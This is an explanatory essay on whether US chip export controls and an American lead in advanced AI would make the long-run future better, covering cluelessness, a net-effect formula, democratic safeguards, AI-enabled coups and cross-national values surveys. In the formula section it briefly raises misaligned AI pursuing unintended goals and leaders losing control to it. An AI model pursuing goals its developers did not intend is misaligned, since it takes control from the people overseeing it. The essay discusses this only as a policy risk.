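# Can anyone know whether changing who controls advanced AI makes the long-run future better?

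## What it means to ask whether a change of leader is good in the long run

Many of the governments, companies and donors who work on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that the future will go better if one actor rather than another leads in the technology. Usually they want the United States to stay ahead of China. Some people want a particular company to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Whether anyone can know that such a lead would make the future better is a harder question when the very distant future counts as well as the next ten years. The question draws on political science, the study of AI risk, and a part of philosophy that deals with choices whose consequences nobody can foresee.

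### A decision about chips

In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to acting on the belief. Training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. American firms such as Nvidia design the best ones, and the US government already limits their sale to China. Lawmakers were pressing for at least four more bills, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). One would give Congress more power over chip exports, and another would make companies track where their chips go. A third concerns chipmaking equipment from allied countries, and a fourth concerns Chinese firms that rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The main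 one would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

Suppose a legislator, or a donor to a group that lobbies for the bills, wants to know whether to support them. An ordinary reason to do so is that the US does not want the Chinese military to benefit from the chips. Someone who cares only about the military balance over the next decade needs to consider only that reason.

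The best-known defenders of the export controls go further. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in early 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that both the US and China will have extremely powerful AI if China can get millions of chips, and that otherwise only the US and its allies will, at least for a while. He was unsure that their lead would last, but thought it "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help to build better ones. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if the lead goes the other way, he fears governments will use AI to repress people in ways that would be extremely hard to reform or overthrow, and possibly a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He called refusing to sell chips and chipmaking tools to China perhaps the most important single step available. Anthropic's position paper *2028*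 (2026) likewise presents the contest as one over who shapes the values and rules of an AI-enabled future.

An 18-month ban is a small measure, so the claim that it would prevent permanent tyranny depends on two beliefs. The first is that the decisive years are the next few, while China still cannot make enough good chips of its own. The second is that whoever is ahead in those years may stay ahead. If the lead doesn't last, the ban's effects fade as Chinese chipmakers catch up. The ban might still be worth passing, but not as a way to prevent permanent tyranny.

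Amodei has also given a more modest reason for export controls, listing them among policies that preserve options while nobody knows what effects AI will have. This reason still depends partly on a judgment about the long run, because options are valuable for what people later do with them, and chip controls preserve one side's options while reducing the other's.

### Terms

An *actor* is a state, a company or a coalition that might lead in AI. The people in charge of an actor may change, so the United States counts as the same actor in 2027 and 2060 even if its leaders want quite different things. *Advanced AI* means AI that can do most work, including research and government, at least as well as people. An actor *leads* if it is first to advanced AI or ahead in it. *Shifting the lead* means any action that makes one actor more likely to lead instead of another, such as export controls,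 a subsidy for data centres, or an engineer's choice to join one company instead of its competitor.

*Lock-in* occurs when some values or institutions become stable for a very long time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one way this could happen. Decision-makers write a constitution, give an AI the goal of enforcing it and the power to do so, and store copies of that AI in several places. From time to time they reload the original to check that later versions have not drifted from their goals. The author is not very confident that anything like this will occur. A decent constitution could last as long as a cruel one, so lock-in is not bad by definition.

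The *sign* of an action is whether its expected effect on the value of the whole future is positive or negative. The expected effect is the average of the possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. A legislator can vote on a chip bill without knowing how good it is, but the bill's sign still depends on everything it might cause, including centuries from now. An error in estimating one large, distant effect can change the sign from positive to negative.

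### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call the general difficulty cluelessness. The most useful distinction within it comes from Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016), which starts with someone helping an old lady across the road. The help changes the timing of both their journeys by a few seconds, which affects other people's journeys, until somewhere a couple conceives a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping.

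Greaves argues that such effects neither die away nor cancel out. The number of people affected grows with each generation. And if each of n remote effects independently adds or subtracts one unit of value, the total's typical distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of n. Over the whole of history, the helper has probably done far more good or harm through strangers' children than by helping the old lady.

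The helper can still decide by considering only the old lady and the traffic. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exactly matching story in which *not* helping does, and there is no reason to think either story more likely. If the two are given equal probability, the remote effects add nothing to the *expected* value of helping. The helper faces *simple cluelessness*, which means not knowing an action's remote effects when there is no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.

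Choosing which job to accept is different. Suppose one offer is from a hospital and the other is from a firm that makes medical software. The hospital job would surely help some patients. The software might help many more, or it might crowd out care that worked better. These reasons point in different directions, but they are not symmetrical. Greaves calls a 
case *complex cluelessness* when there are some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better, there are some reasons to think the same of the other option, and it is unclear how to weigh them. The method that worked in the roadside case fails here, since no plausible principle requires people to give a claim a probability of one half just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

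*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Greaves also raises a doubt in the other direction, since people regularly choose jobs without becoming paralysed, and someone who froze at every inconclusive choice would seem unwell. So a question can meet all three conditions and still leave room for sensible judgement.

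The chip decision looks like the complex kind. The bills could help prevent an AI-run surveillance state that no longer needs human enforcers, but whoever benefits from them might misuse its lead. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of worries, after the Chinese Communist Party, because AI tools need so few people to run them that a government could get around the usual safeguards. Beijing also denounced the curbs when Congress moved in July to put three chip measures into the defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Some observers expect controls to speed up China's own chip industry, a worry that Anthropic considers and rejects. The reasons on each side are not offset by matching reasons on the other. The record of mass surveillance in Xinjiang, for example, is evidence about one government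 in particular. Somebody has to weigh these reasons, perhaps with evidence that supports only a range of expected values (an *imprecise expected value*) and without being able to list all the outcomes that matter (*unawareness*).

### Three questions in one

Much of the argument about who should lead slides between three questions:

- Which actor is better today?
- Which actor would produce the better future if it led?
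- Is a given attempt to shift the lead good?

A person can prefer the United States today because of its elections, courts and free press, and still be unsure about the future it would produce. That future depends on what an actor does after gaining a kind of power that no government has held before, and such power would strain the institutions that make the actor attractive now. Amodei notes that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

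Knowing which leader would be better for the long-run future also wouldn't settle what to do about the chip bills. The bills might not change who leads, or they might succeed but make a war or a reckless race to build advanced AI more likely along the way.

Someone who sees little difference between the US and China as leaders in AI could still have a reason to support the controls. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei worried that if the two countries stay evenly matched, basically nothing will stop either from pushing ahead with the technology. If that is right, a clear lead might be safer than a tie, almost regardless of who holds it. This argument depends heavily on whether the controls would produce a clear lead.

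### A formula for the net effect

One line of algebra keeps these considerations apart:

net effect = q·a·s·d − r·v

| Symbol | Meaning | In the case of the chip bills |
|---|---|---|
| q | Change in the probability that the favoured actor leads | How much likelier an American lead becomes if the bills pass |
| a | Probability that leading becomes lasting human control | Whether people can turn being ahead in AI into lock-in |
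| s | Probability that the actor still has the character that made people favour it | Whether the US is still a working democracy at that point |
| d | Difference in the value of the future | The gap between the future a democratic US would shape and the one China's rulers would |
| r | Added risk of catastrophe from the attempt | The extra chance of war, or of a disaster through haste |
| v | Value of the future at stake | What such a catastrophe would destroy |

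The definition of *a* includes the word "human" because the leader might lose control to *misaligned AI*, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If that happens, it hardly matters which leader's developers built the AI.

The first product comes from comparing two worlds. Write F for the value of a future that the favoured actor shapes with its character intact, C for one that it shapes after its character has changed, R for one that the rival shapes, and N for one in which nobody gains lasting human control. Then:

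- if the favoured actor leads, the expected value is a·[s·F + (1 − s)·C] + (1 − a)·N;
- if the rival leads, it is a·R + (1 − a)·N.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the N terms and leaves a·[s·(F − R) + (1 − s)·(C − R)]. The main simplifying assumption is that a changed actor is on average no better than its rival. Setting C equal to R removes the last term and, since d is F − R, leaves a·s·d. Multiplying this by q, the amount by which the attempt moves the odds from one world to the other, gives the benefit.

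The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A United States that had slid into one-party rule might keep some habits of tolerance, which would make C higher than R, and the formula would then understate the value of shifting the lead. Or someone who dismantles a democracy from within might be worse than the rulers of an established autocracy, and the formula would overstate that value. R also has to be an average, because the rival can change too, possibly for the better.

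A second simplification, that a is the same for both actors, may matter as much. Many defenders of chip controls would object that an authoritarian government is much keener to make its control permanent. If so, the comparison gains an extra term, equal to R − N multiplied by the difference between the two values of a. This term favours the controls whenever a future under the rival is worse than one that nobody controls permanently.

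For the sign alone, it helps to rearrange. As long as q and v are positive, the attempt has a positive sign when

r/q < a·s·(d/v).

The left side is the risk of catastrophe that the attempt adds, divided by how much it shifts the probability of who leads. On the right side, d/v is the value that depends on who leads, divided by the value a catastrophe would destroy. The factors a and s then reduce this ratio, since neither can exceed one. This can make the benefit seem to depend on more steps than the risk does, and so seem less likely, but that is partly because only the benefit has been split into steps. One could also split r into the steps from the controls to a crisis, from the crisis to a war, and from the war to a catastrophe from which civilisation does not recover.

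The symbols q, d and r can also be negative. If controls push China to build a better chip industry than it would otherwise have had, q might be negative, and the attempt would help the rival. If the favoured actor would produce the worse future, d is negative. If a clear lead is safer than a tie, r may be negative. The second half of the formula would then be a gain, and the controls could be worth having even if d were zero.

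## Would democratic governments use advanced AI better than authoritarian ones?

In the formula for the net effect, *d* is the gap between the future the favoured actor would shape and the one its rival would shape. People who want the United States to lead nearly always argue that the gap favours it because the US is a democracy and China is a one-party state. That argument contains at least four separate claims.

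- Elections and courts allow a society to notice its mistakes and undo them.
- Where many people and institutions share power, it is hard for anyone to set up a permanent tyranny.
- Open debate lets people's moral views improve.
- Free societies take up new moral claims, such as those made on behalf of women or animals, sooner than other societies do.

Someone who mostly fears disaster will care about courts and shared power, but hoping for a future far better than the present also requires the claims about moral progress to be true.

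### Two scenarios and a coalition

Anthropic's paper on 2028 describes two versions of that year. In one, the US has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't get the abilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules for AI. In the other, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese state uses them in its economy, army and security services more effectively than the US does, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

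Anthropic prefers the first version because it expects the political system where people build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for its use, and so affect whose interests it serves. The most concrete part of the argument is that AI could replace police officers and soldiers. Dictators have always needed large numbers of them to spy on, arrest and shoot people, and some of them refuse.

This is a good reason to fear a dictatorship with AI, but it's less clear what an American lead would do about it. In Anthropic's second scenario, models a few months behind the best are good enough to automate repression. In the first, China gets similar models a year or two later. Unless something else changes in the meantime, the lead would only delay automated repression in China.

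Panickssery (2026), in *China Derangement Syndrome*, distinguishes three fears that people often conflate. China might overthrow Western governments. It might become so rich and admired that much of the world copies its system. Or it might secure its own regime so well that nobody could ever remove it. Panickssery notes that Amodei's warning about autocracies that would be extremely difficult to overthrow fits the third fear. A lead in AI helps with the third fear only if the US and its allies use it to change how China is governed.

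In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described how democracies might use advanced AI better than authoritarian governments. He saw no strong reason to believe that AI would favour democracy or peace by itself, since autocrats could use it for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and gain clear military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy, until even its adversaries were better off giving up the contest. At best, this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union dissolved. Uncensored information and an AI adviser for every dissident might then gradually weaken the remaining dictatorships from within.

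The plan had changed somewhat by 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would admit countries that are not natural allies if they meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards against abuse by their own governments. This is an improvement because it judges governments by what they do with AI. But the US could also fail such a test, and the plan leaves every member full authority over its own affairs, so it is unclear who would make the strongest member comply. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

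Building AI in a democracy may also not be enough to make it serve democratic ends. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, cites the internet as a warning, since American engineers designed it to resist central control and the Chinese government, with help from American companies, turned it into a tool for surveillance and censorship. Drexel thinks AI can carry its makers' values more directly than the internet could, because developers can train values into a model. Chinese regulations already require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". He finds American efforts to shape AI's values much less deliberate, and suspects that American AI products so far weaken democracy more than they strengthen it, for example through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation.

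The Chinese rule is evidence of what Beijing wants from AI at home, but much weaker evidence of what China would do if it led the world in AI.

### Noticing and undoing mistakes

In the LessWrong forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked for a justification of an assumption that many people in the field treat as an axiom. The assumption is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what "advanced AI" means here, would be worse under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) than under the US government (USG). Tomás B. is a citizen of neither country and found it far from obvious which side to support.

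The most persuasive commenters compared how the US and China discover their mistakes, rather than what each country stands for. One expected the world to hear less about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, and recalled how the Chinese Communist Party had suppressed information about the origins of COVID-19. In the US, voters, judges, journalists and non-profit groups can obstruct a bad decision. Another commenter argued that elections will give Americans a couple of opportunities to change direction before anyone locks in the long-run future, while China might not get any. If AI eliminated most people's incomes, American voters might choose something close to socialism and still call it capitalism, much as China adopted markets after Mao but kept the language of communism.

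Someone else objected that the leading AI companies publish little in either country. That is a fair point, but journalists can still print a leak in only one of the two.

A bigger problem is that democratic checks may be too slow. Amodei complains that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". The case for chip controls assumes that the next few years are decisive. If so, the US may hold only one presidential election in that time, and important court cases can take as long. Faster AI progress therefore makes a lead matter more while leaving elections and courts less able to correct whoever has it.

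China also has ways of correcting mistakes. A commenter replying to Tomás B. described the theory behind its system, in which the party is supposed to represent the masses, who will force it back on track if a leader becomes an unpopular dictator, whereas Americans guard against dictatorship by giving each individual a vote. Imperial China had a similar idea, the mandate of heaven, under which an oppressive ruler lost the right to rule and revolt became legitimate. The theory is partly right, since the party does respond to discontent that could threaten it. But it depends on the masses being able to force the party to change, and AI that replaces police and soldiers would take away much of that ability.

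The LessWrong essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) suggests that a Chinese engineer who noticed a dangerous AI could probably report it to the party but not to the public. The response would then depend on whether officials wanted to hear bad news, and the essay mentions Chernobyl as a reason to doubt that they would.

The same essay counts a dispute between Anthropic and the US government against the US. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California sided with Anthropic over one such designation, on the ground that it was retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court left a second designation in force. Anthropic was able to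 fight the government openly over military AI and win in one of two courts, which is evidence that American courts still constrain the executive. But they did so only partly, and the cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier, not the broader question of what it may do with AI.

### Does the winner stay a democracy?

Anthropic's point about police and soldiers applies to democracies too. An American president who wanted to stay in power illegally would today need thousands of officers and officials to cooperate. Their ability to refuse is one of the main ways a democracy disperses power.

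Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes what happens as AI takes over government officials' jobs. Governments will use AI in areas where they alone have power, such as the military, intelligence and punitive law enforcement. Companies often can't check what the government does with their models, because contracts frequently forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures lack the access and expertise to do so. Once AI does the work of officials, nobody is left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) conclude in *AI-enabled coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power this way in an established democracy.

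Amodei shares the worry and has proposed remedies. He would put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and ban their domestic use. He would stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. He would also give anyone facing a lawsuit or penalty from the government a right to AI as capable as the government's own. These are good ideas, but for now they are mostly proposals, so a person who expects advanced AI within two or three years can't count on them when estimating how the US would use it.

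A commenter under *China won't win the AI race* objected more bluntly that an American victory would put whoever held office at that moment in control, and that "democracy" would have little to do with it. This goes too far as things stand. Private companies build American AI, no president can order Congress or the courts around, and many more people could stop a would-be dictator in Washington than one in Beijing. However, the essay predicts, as do several people on these threads, that the government will take over the leading AI projects as they approach the most powerful systems, as it surely would have done if private companies had been about to build the first nuclear bomb. This would remove one of the main obstacles to a dictatorship.

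Some writers think AI weakens democratic checks in more basic ways. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that an AI agent's conduct is neither legal nor illegal, because the agent is not a legal person and punishment can't deter it. He concludes that neither democratic nor authoritarian states can hold this new power to account. That seems too strong, because courts can still punish the people and companies that deploy the agent. An op-ed in the Oman Observer raises a simpler concern, that AI surveillance may make closed political systems more stable than open ones, whose transparency and checks could become liabilities during rapid change. If so, Americans have more reason to fear a dictatorship that leads in AI, but also less reason to assume that their own system would survive if the United States led.

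The case for a democratic lead also contains a tension. It rests partly on the claim that democracies don't make their power permanent, so *a* in the formula, the probability that leading becomes lasting control, would be lower for the US than for China. Yet Amodei hopes that the coalition will turn its lead into a durable advantage. An "eternal 1991" would be a gentler kind of lock-in. Many countries would govern themselves and voters could still replace their leaders, but nobody outside the coalition could challenge its military advantage. The more durable that advantage is, the more the long-run future depends on how democracies treat people outside them.

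### People without a vote

Tomás B. wondered what life would be like for a non-citizen under either country's AI. The usual praise of checks and balances doesn't answer that question, because courts and elections mainly protect the people who can use them, and more than nine in ten people alive today can't vote in American elections.

Even careful proposals tend to protect a country's own citizens but not people abroad. Amodei writes of fully autonomous weapons that "there is no justification for their use against Americans", but accepts that countries may need them against foreign adversaries. His essay is mostly about US policy, and the coalition it proposes would require other members to protect their own citizens. But neither the protection for Americans nor this requirement restrains what one member does to people in another country. A Russian emigrant commenting on *China Derangement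 Syndrome* had noticed the same gap in Anthropic's position, which ruled out mass *domestic* surveillance. When the commenter complained, several Americans, some of them employees of AI companies, replied that foreigners should be more relaxed about American surveillance.

The record of how each country has treated foreigners therefore matters more than it might seem. Panickssery thinks this record favours China. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the US has over 700. China spends 1.7 per cent of its GDP on the military, against 3.4 per cent for the US, and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has rarely backed coups abroad. Panickssery also quotes Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who thought Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, while China "does not proselytize".

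Panickssery also claimed that China has never attacked a country that does not border it. Commenters gave counterexamples, including a 15th-century expedition to Sri Lanka, and one wrote that a state can conquer much of the world by attacking one neighbour after another. Since 1949, China has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. The post left out Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force.

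In the most interesting reply, a commenter argued that a weak country's restraint is little evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, since a country with a weak navy will look peaceful overseas whether or not it is. The commenter recalled a Chinese slogan about hiding one's strength and biding one's time. Panickssery accepts part of this, and points out that a European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army.

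If this is right, the US record is more informative than China's. The US has been the world's strongest country for about 80 years, so its conduct is evidence of what it does with power. Some of that evidence is bad, such as the coups it backed and the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. But the US also had the world's only nuclear weapons for four years after the Second World War and did not use them to conquer anyone, although its arsenal was small and its public wanted the troops home. China's record leaves more uncertainty about how well or badly it would use such power. Being confident either that China would conquer the world or that it wouldn't goes well beyond the evidence.

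Foreigners would also care about who gets the wealth. A commenter replying to Tomás B. expected China to share the proceeds of AI more equally, since American workers' wages have stagnated while the very rich have grown richer. Another answered that Xi Jinping, China's leader, is openly hostile to what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to subsidise heavy industry over consumers. *China won't win the AI race* suggests judging each country by how it distributes the abundance it already has. The US does poorly in that comparison. But both arguments are mostly about sharing among a country's own citizens, and a good welfare state is weak evidence that a country would be generous to foreigners.

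Animals can't vote, and *digital minds* (AI systems or simulated people that might be conscious) couldn't either unless humans let them. A democracy may well treat both as badly as a dictatorship would, and American factory farming shows that democracies can treat animals badly. Both groups benefit from a free society only if its citizens come to care about them, so their prospects depend on moral progress.

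### Moral progress and the example of Taiwan

A more philosophical argument for an American lead starts from the concession that life under a permanent Chinese Communist Party could be fairly pleasant for most people. If what matters is the welfare of everyone who will ever live, perhaps trillions of people, then the persecution of the Uyghurs, though a terrible wrong, is by itself little evidence about the average future life. Repression might even ease. Rulers police speech partly because they are afraid of losing power, and a government whose drones could stop any uprising would have less to fear from a critical article. AI might also help central planners avoid disasters such as the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward.

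Some of these concessions are too optimistic. Secure dictatorships have seldom relaxed much, and free speech has limited value if it can never change anything. But the argument doesn't depend on the concessions. Their purpose is to show that the US could still be a much better leader even if they were all true.

A fairly pleasant future may fall far short of the best one. In recent centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, minorities and animals more seriously, and there is no reason to think this process has finished. If there are moral truths still to find, they will probably seem strange by any current ideology's standards, and a society in which people can argue for strange ideas is more likely to find them. Even if there are no such truths, most people would presumably still prefer a future that many groups had helped to choose. A ruling party with an official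 doctrine could instead lock in the moral views of one period, and the loss could be enormous if civilisation spread over many star systems.

This argument and Amodei's reach the same conclusion for nearly opposite reasons. Amodei expects *d* to be large because a future under the party could be a nightmare. According to the argument from moral progress, that future may be decent, but *d* should still be large because the alternative could be wonderful. This second argument depends on the United States doing much more. It can prevent a nightmare just by not creating one itself, but to produce a wonderful future it has to keep its moral debate open after winning and act on the conclusions, even when they are bizarre or require sacrifice.

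Taiwan is the best evidence that China's system of government matters more here than its culture. The island shares much of the mainland's language and heritage, but it has free elections, independent courts and a lively press, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. That contrast would be hard to explain if Chinese values were hostile to individual freedom.

The comparison between Taiwan and China is not a controlled experiment, because Japan ruled Taiwan for 50 years, and the island is small and has long depended on American protection. A commenter replying to Tomás B. also pointed out that Taiwan spent about 40 years under military-backed rule after the Nationalists retreated there from the mainland. So an authoritarian government within Chinese culture did become a democracy, and China might do the same. That possibility raises the average value of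 a future that China leads, unless AI makes the regime so secure that its rulers never feel the pressure to reform that Taiwan's rulers felt.

The societies that argued most openly about rights also ran slave plantations and colonial empires, in some cases for centuries. Open debate eventually helped end both, but so did revolts, wars and outside pressure. A country with a permanent advantage over all others would face much less outside pressure. Open societies also give bad moral ideas room to spread. Americans do not compare favourably in every survey of what people in different countries believe.

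### Institutions and leaders

Much of the online argument is about the characters of Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Commenters credit Xi with a sincere interest in reducing poverty and inequality, and blame him for Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Few of them have a high opinion of Trump's character. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race* granted that an obedient superintelligence might be no worse under the Chinese Communist Party's control than under the current US administration's, but expected the next American government to be better. Others are reassured by the heads of American AI companies, several of whom have written in detail about using AI to cure diseases or share wealth.

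None of this favours one system of government over another. Another commenter there asked people not to confuse the current American regime with the American state, since the regime changes so often. Claims about elections, courts and shared power still apply after such a change, as does the claim that open societies make more moral progress. But claims that Trump is worse than Xi, or that a particular chief executive means well, may not apply after the next election or board meeting. The greater attention to AI safety in American companies and research groups falls between these two kinds of claim, because it depends both on particular people and on the freedom to found organisations and criticise employers.

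American conduct abroad is harder to classify. Replying to the remark about regimes, the essay's author said that much of US foreign policy stays the same from one president to the next, citing Biden's and Trump's support for Israel. To the extent that this is true, foreigners can't expect an election to change how the US treats them, and the record abroad counts against the institutions as well as the leaders.

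Xi faces no election and no independent court, so his character, and that of whoever succeeds him, affects the outcome far more than an American president's normally would. A future led by China could therefore turn out much better or much worse than we would expect on average. But if an American president used AI to escape the control of the courts and Congress, a future led by the United States would also depend on one person's character, and the argument from institutions would give no reason to expect the American leader to be better.

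## What surveys show about values in different countries

Elections and open debate improve the future only if citizens want good things, or come to want them. The difference *d* therefore depends partly on what Americans, Chinese people and others value. Social scientists have surveyed these values for more than 40 years, though hardly ever with the far future in mind.

Patience and concern for future generations would affect how much a country gives up now for people who don't exist yet. Most beings in a large future would be strangers to whoever shaped it, and many might not be human, so concern for strangers and animals matters too. A strong wish to punish would be dangerous in a government that nobody could remove. Moral progress needs people who are tolerant and can change their minds.

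### Patience and generosity

The best data on patience and generosity come from the Global Preference Survey. In 2012 the polling company Gallup put its 12 questions to about 80,000 people in 76 countries, including 2,574 in China and 1,072 in the United States. Falk, Becker and colleagues designed the survey and reported the results in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). To choose the questions, they had 409 German students make choices in a laboratory for real money and answer a long list of possible survey questions, then kept the questions that best predicted the students' choices.

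To measure patience, interviewers asked people whether they would rather have 100 euros today or 154 euros in a year, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. The next question raised the later sum to 185 euros for people who chose the money today and lowered it to 125 euros for people who chose to wait. After five such questions, the researchers knew roughly how much extra money each person would want for waiting a year. People also rated their own willingness to wait.

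The table gives average scores that Falk and colleagues calculated for three groups of countries. Zero is the world average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| | US, Canada and Australia | Western Europe | South and East Asia | Share of variation that lies between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 12.3% |
| Trust | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 8.2% |
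| Readiness to punish or take revenge | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 7.0% |

The Asian column combines China with 12 other countries, from Japan to Pakistan, so it is only a rough guide to China. Most of the differences are small. If you pick one person at random from the English-speaking group and one from South and East Asia, the first will be more patient about 70 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The second will be more willing to punish or take revenge only about 53 times in 100.

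The last column shows that people differ far more from their compatriots than countries differ from each other. Careless answers exaggerate the variation within countries, but probably not by enough to change this result. Falk and colleagues calculated that, for willingness to take risks, such errors would have to be twice as large as earlier research suggests to change it.

The largest gap in the table is in patience, and it also depends on how researchers measure patience. Our World in Data's *Which are the most patient countries in the world?* uses the Gallup data and ranks the US third of the 76 countries, behind Sweden and the Netherlands and ahead of Japan. But *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) compared Americans and Japanese on several other measures, and the Japanese were more patient on all of them. On one measure, 68.6 per cent of the Japanese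 chose later income over earlier income, against 41.8 per cent of the Americans.

Researchers sometimes use a World Values Survey question about whether children should learn thrift as a measure of patience. Across 60 countries, Falk and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between the answers and their own measure of patience. Someone arguing that one country thinks further ahead than another can therefore probably find a measure that supports the claim.

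Being willing to wait a year for 154 euros is very different from caring about people in the year 3000. Patience also isn't good in itself, since it may well make a tyrant worse.

Altruism is closer to what matters. Survey respondents said how willing they were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate. South and East Asians scored above the world average but below the English-speaking group. Actual donations differ much more. China came last of 24 large countries in charitable giving, at 0.03 per cent of GDP, while the US gave 1.44 per cent. Donations also depend on tax rules, religion and what the state already pays for, so this 48-fold gap doesn't show an equal gap in kindness. Western Europeans scored slightly below the world average on altruism, yet they fund some of the world's most generous welfare states.

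None of Gallup's 12 questions mentions animals or people who are not yet born. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) is slightly more relevant. It compares the ethical principles that people in four countries want AI systems to follow. Chinese respondents gave less weight than average to privacy and to avoiding harm, while Australians gave more and Germans were close to the average. Respondents in all four countries gave little weight to sustainability, the principle most relevant to later generations. These surveys provide little evidence about how much people care about the beings who would make up most of a large future.

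### Crime and punishment

There is more evidence about punishment, because people in so many countries argue about the death penalty. *Public Support for the Death Penalty in China* (Liu, 2020) used a national sample of 31,664 people, of whom 68 per cent supported the death penalty and 31 per cent opposed it. That support is weaker than in some other East Asian societies. Chinese elites supported the death penalty more than the general public did.

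Jiang, Lambert and colleagues (2010) had earlier surveyed college students in three countries and found the most support in China, followed by Japan and then the US. But Chinese students may have more in common with the elites in Liu's data than with the public. If so, comparing students makes China as a whole look more punitive than it is.

For the long run, people's reasons matter more than the totals. Someone who supports executions to deter murder would have little reason to want them once AI could prevent murder, but someone who thinks murderers deserve to suffer would still want them to suffer. Researchers compared 524 students at one Chinese university with 484 at one in the American Midwest and found that the best predictor of support for the death penalty was belief in deterrence in China and belief in retribution in the US. The Americans were more likely to believe in "an eye for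 an eye", although they were less willing to give the government a right to revenge. So China may execute more people while Americans hold more beliefs that could outlast any practical need for punishment, though a comparison of two universities can't settle that.

### A survey about hell

One argument for preferring a Chinese lead in AI is that somebody who thinks sinners should burn forever might try to build a hell if they controlled very advanced technology. Most Chinese people are atheists or agnostics, so they are unlikely to hold this belief, which is far more common in the West.

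For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus, Clare Harris and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about whether they would want a system of eternal punishment. One statement was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Another was that we should have a system which makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and a third was that the respondent would create such a system if they could. People answered on a seven-point scale.

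The authors then looked for respondents who seemed to mean what they said. To count as "consistent and concerning", a respondent had to agree with a statement, choose "Forever" (the last of 11 options) when asked how long the most evil people should suffer extreme pain, and answer at least 1 per cent when asked what proportion of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

For the statement about creating hell, 11–14 per cent of people in the US, the UK and Pakistan met this definition, compared with 19–25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Across the statements, the figures were about 16–19 per cent for China and 10–14 per cent for the US. So the argument about atheism fails on this evidence, and if anything the survey counts slightly against China.

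Online survey data can be unreliable because many respondents are paid for each survey and click through as fast as they can. The study therefore excluded everyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. Respondents were also asked what proportion of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what proportion deserves eternal pain, and anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110 per cent was excluded. About a third of the original sample, 1,084 people, remained after these exclusions, including only 13 per cent of respondents in Pakistan.

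Including the excluded answers would have greatly changed the results. Among 2,980 nearly unfiltered responses, a quarter of the Chinese respondents apparently believed that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserves eternal unbearable pain. After filtering, a quarter put the share at 10 per cent or more. That is still alarming, but the 58 per cent figure mostly reflects people dragging a slider to a random place.

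Careless answers can also make two countries with identical views look different. Suppose that 10 per cent of people in both countries really want hell, but that 10 per cent of the Americans and 60 per cent of the Chinese answer at random. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, so about 43 per cent of the random answers would count as agreement. The survey would then show that 13 per cent of Americans and 30 per cent of Chinese people want hell.

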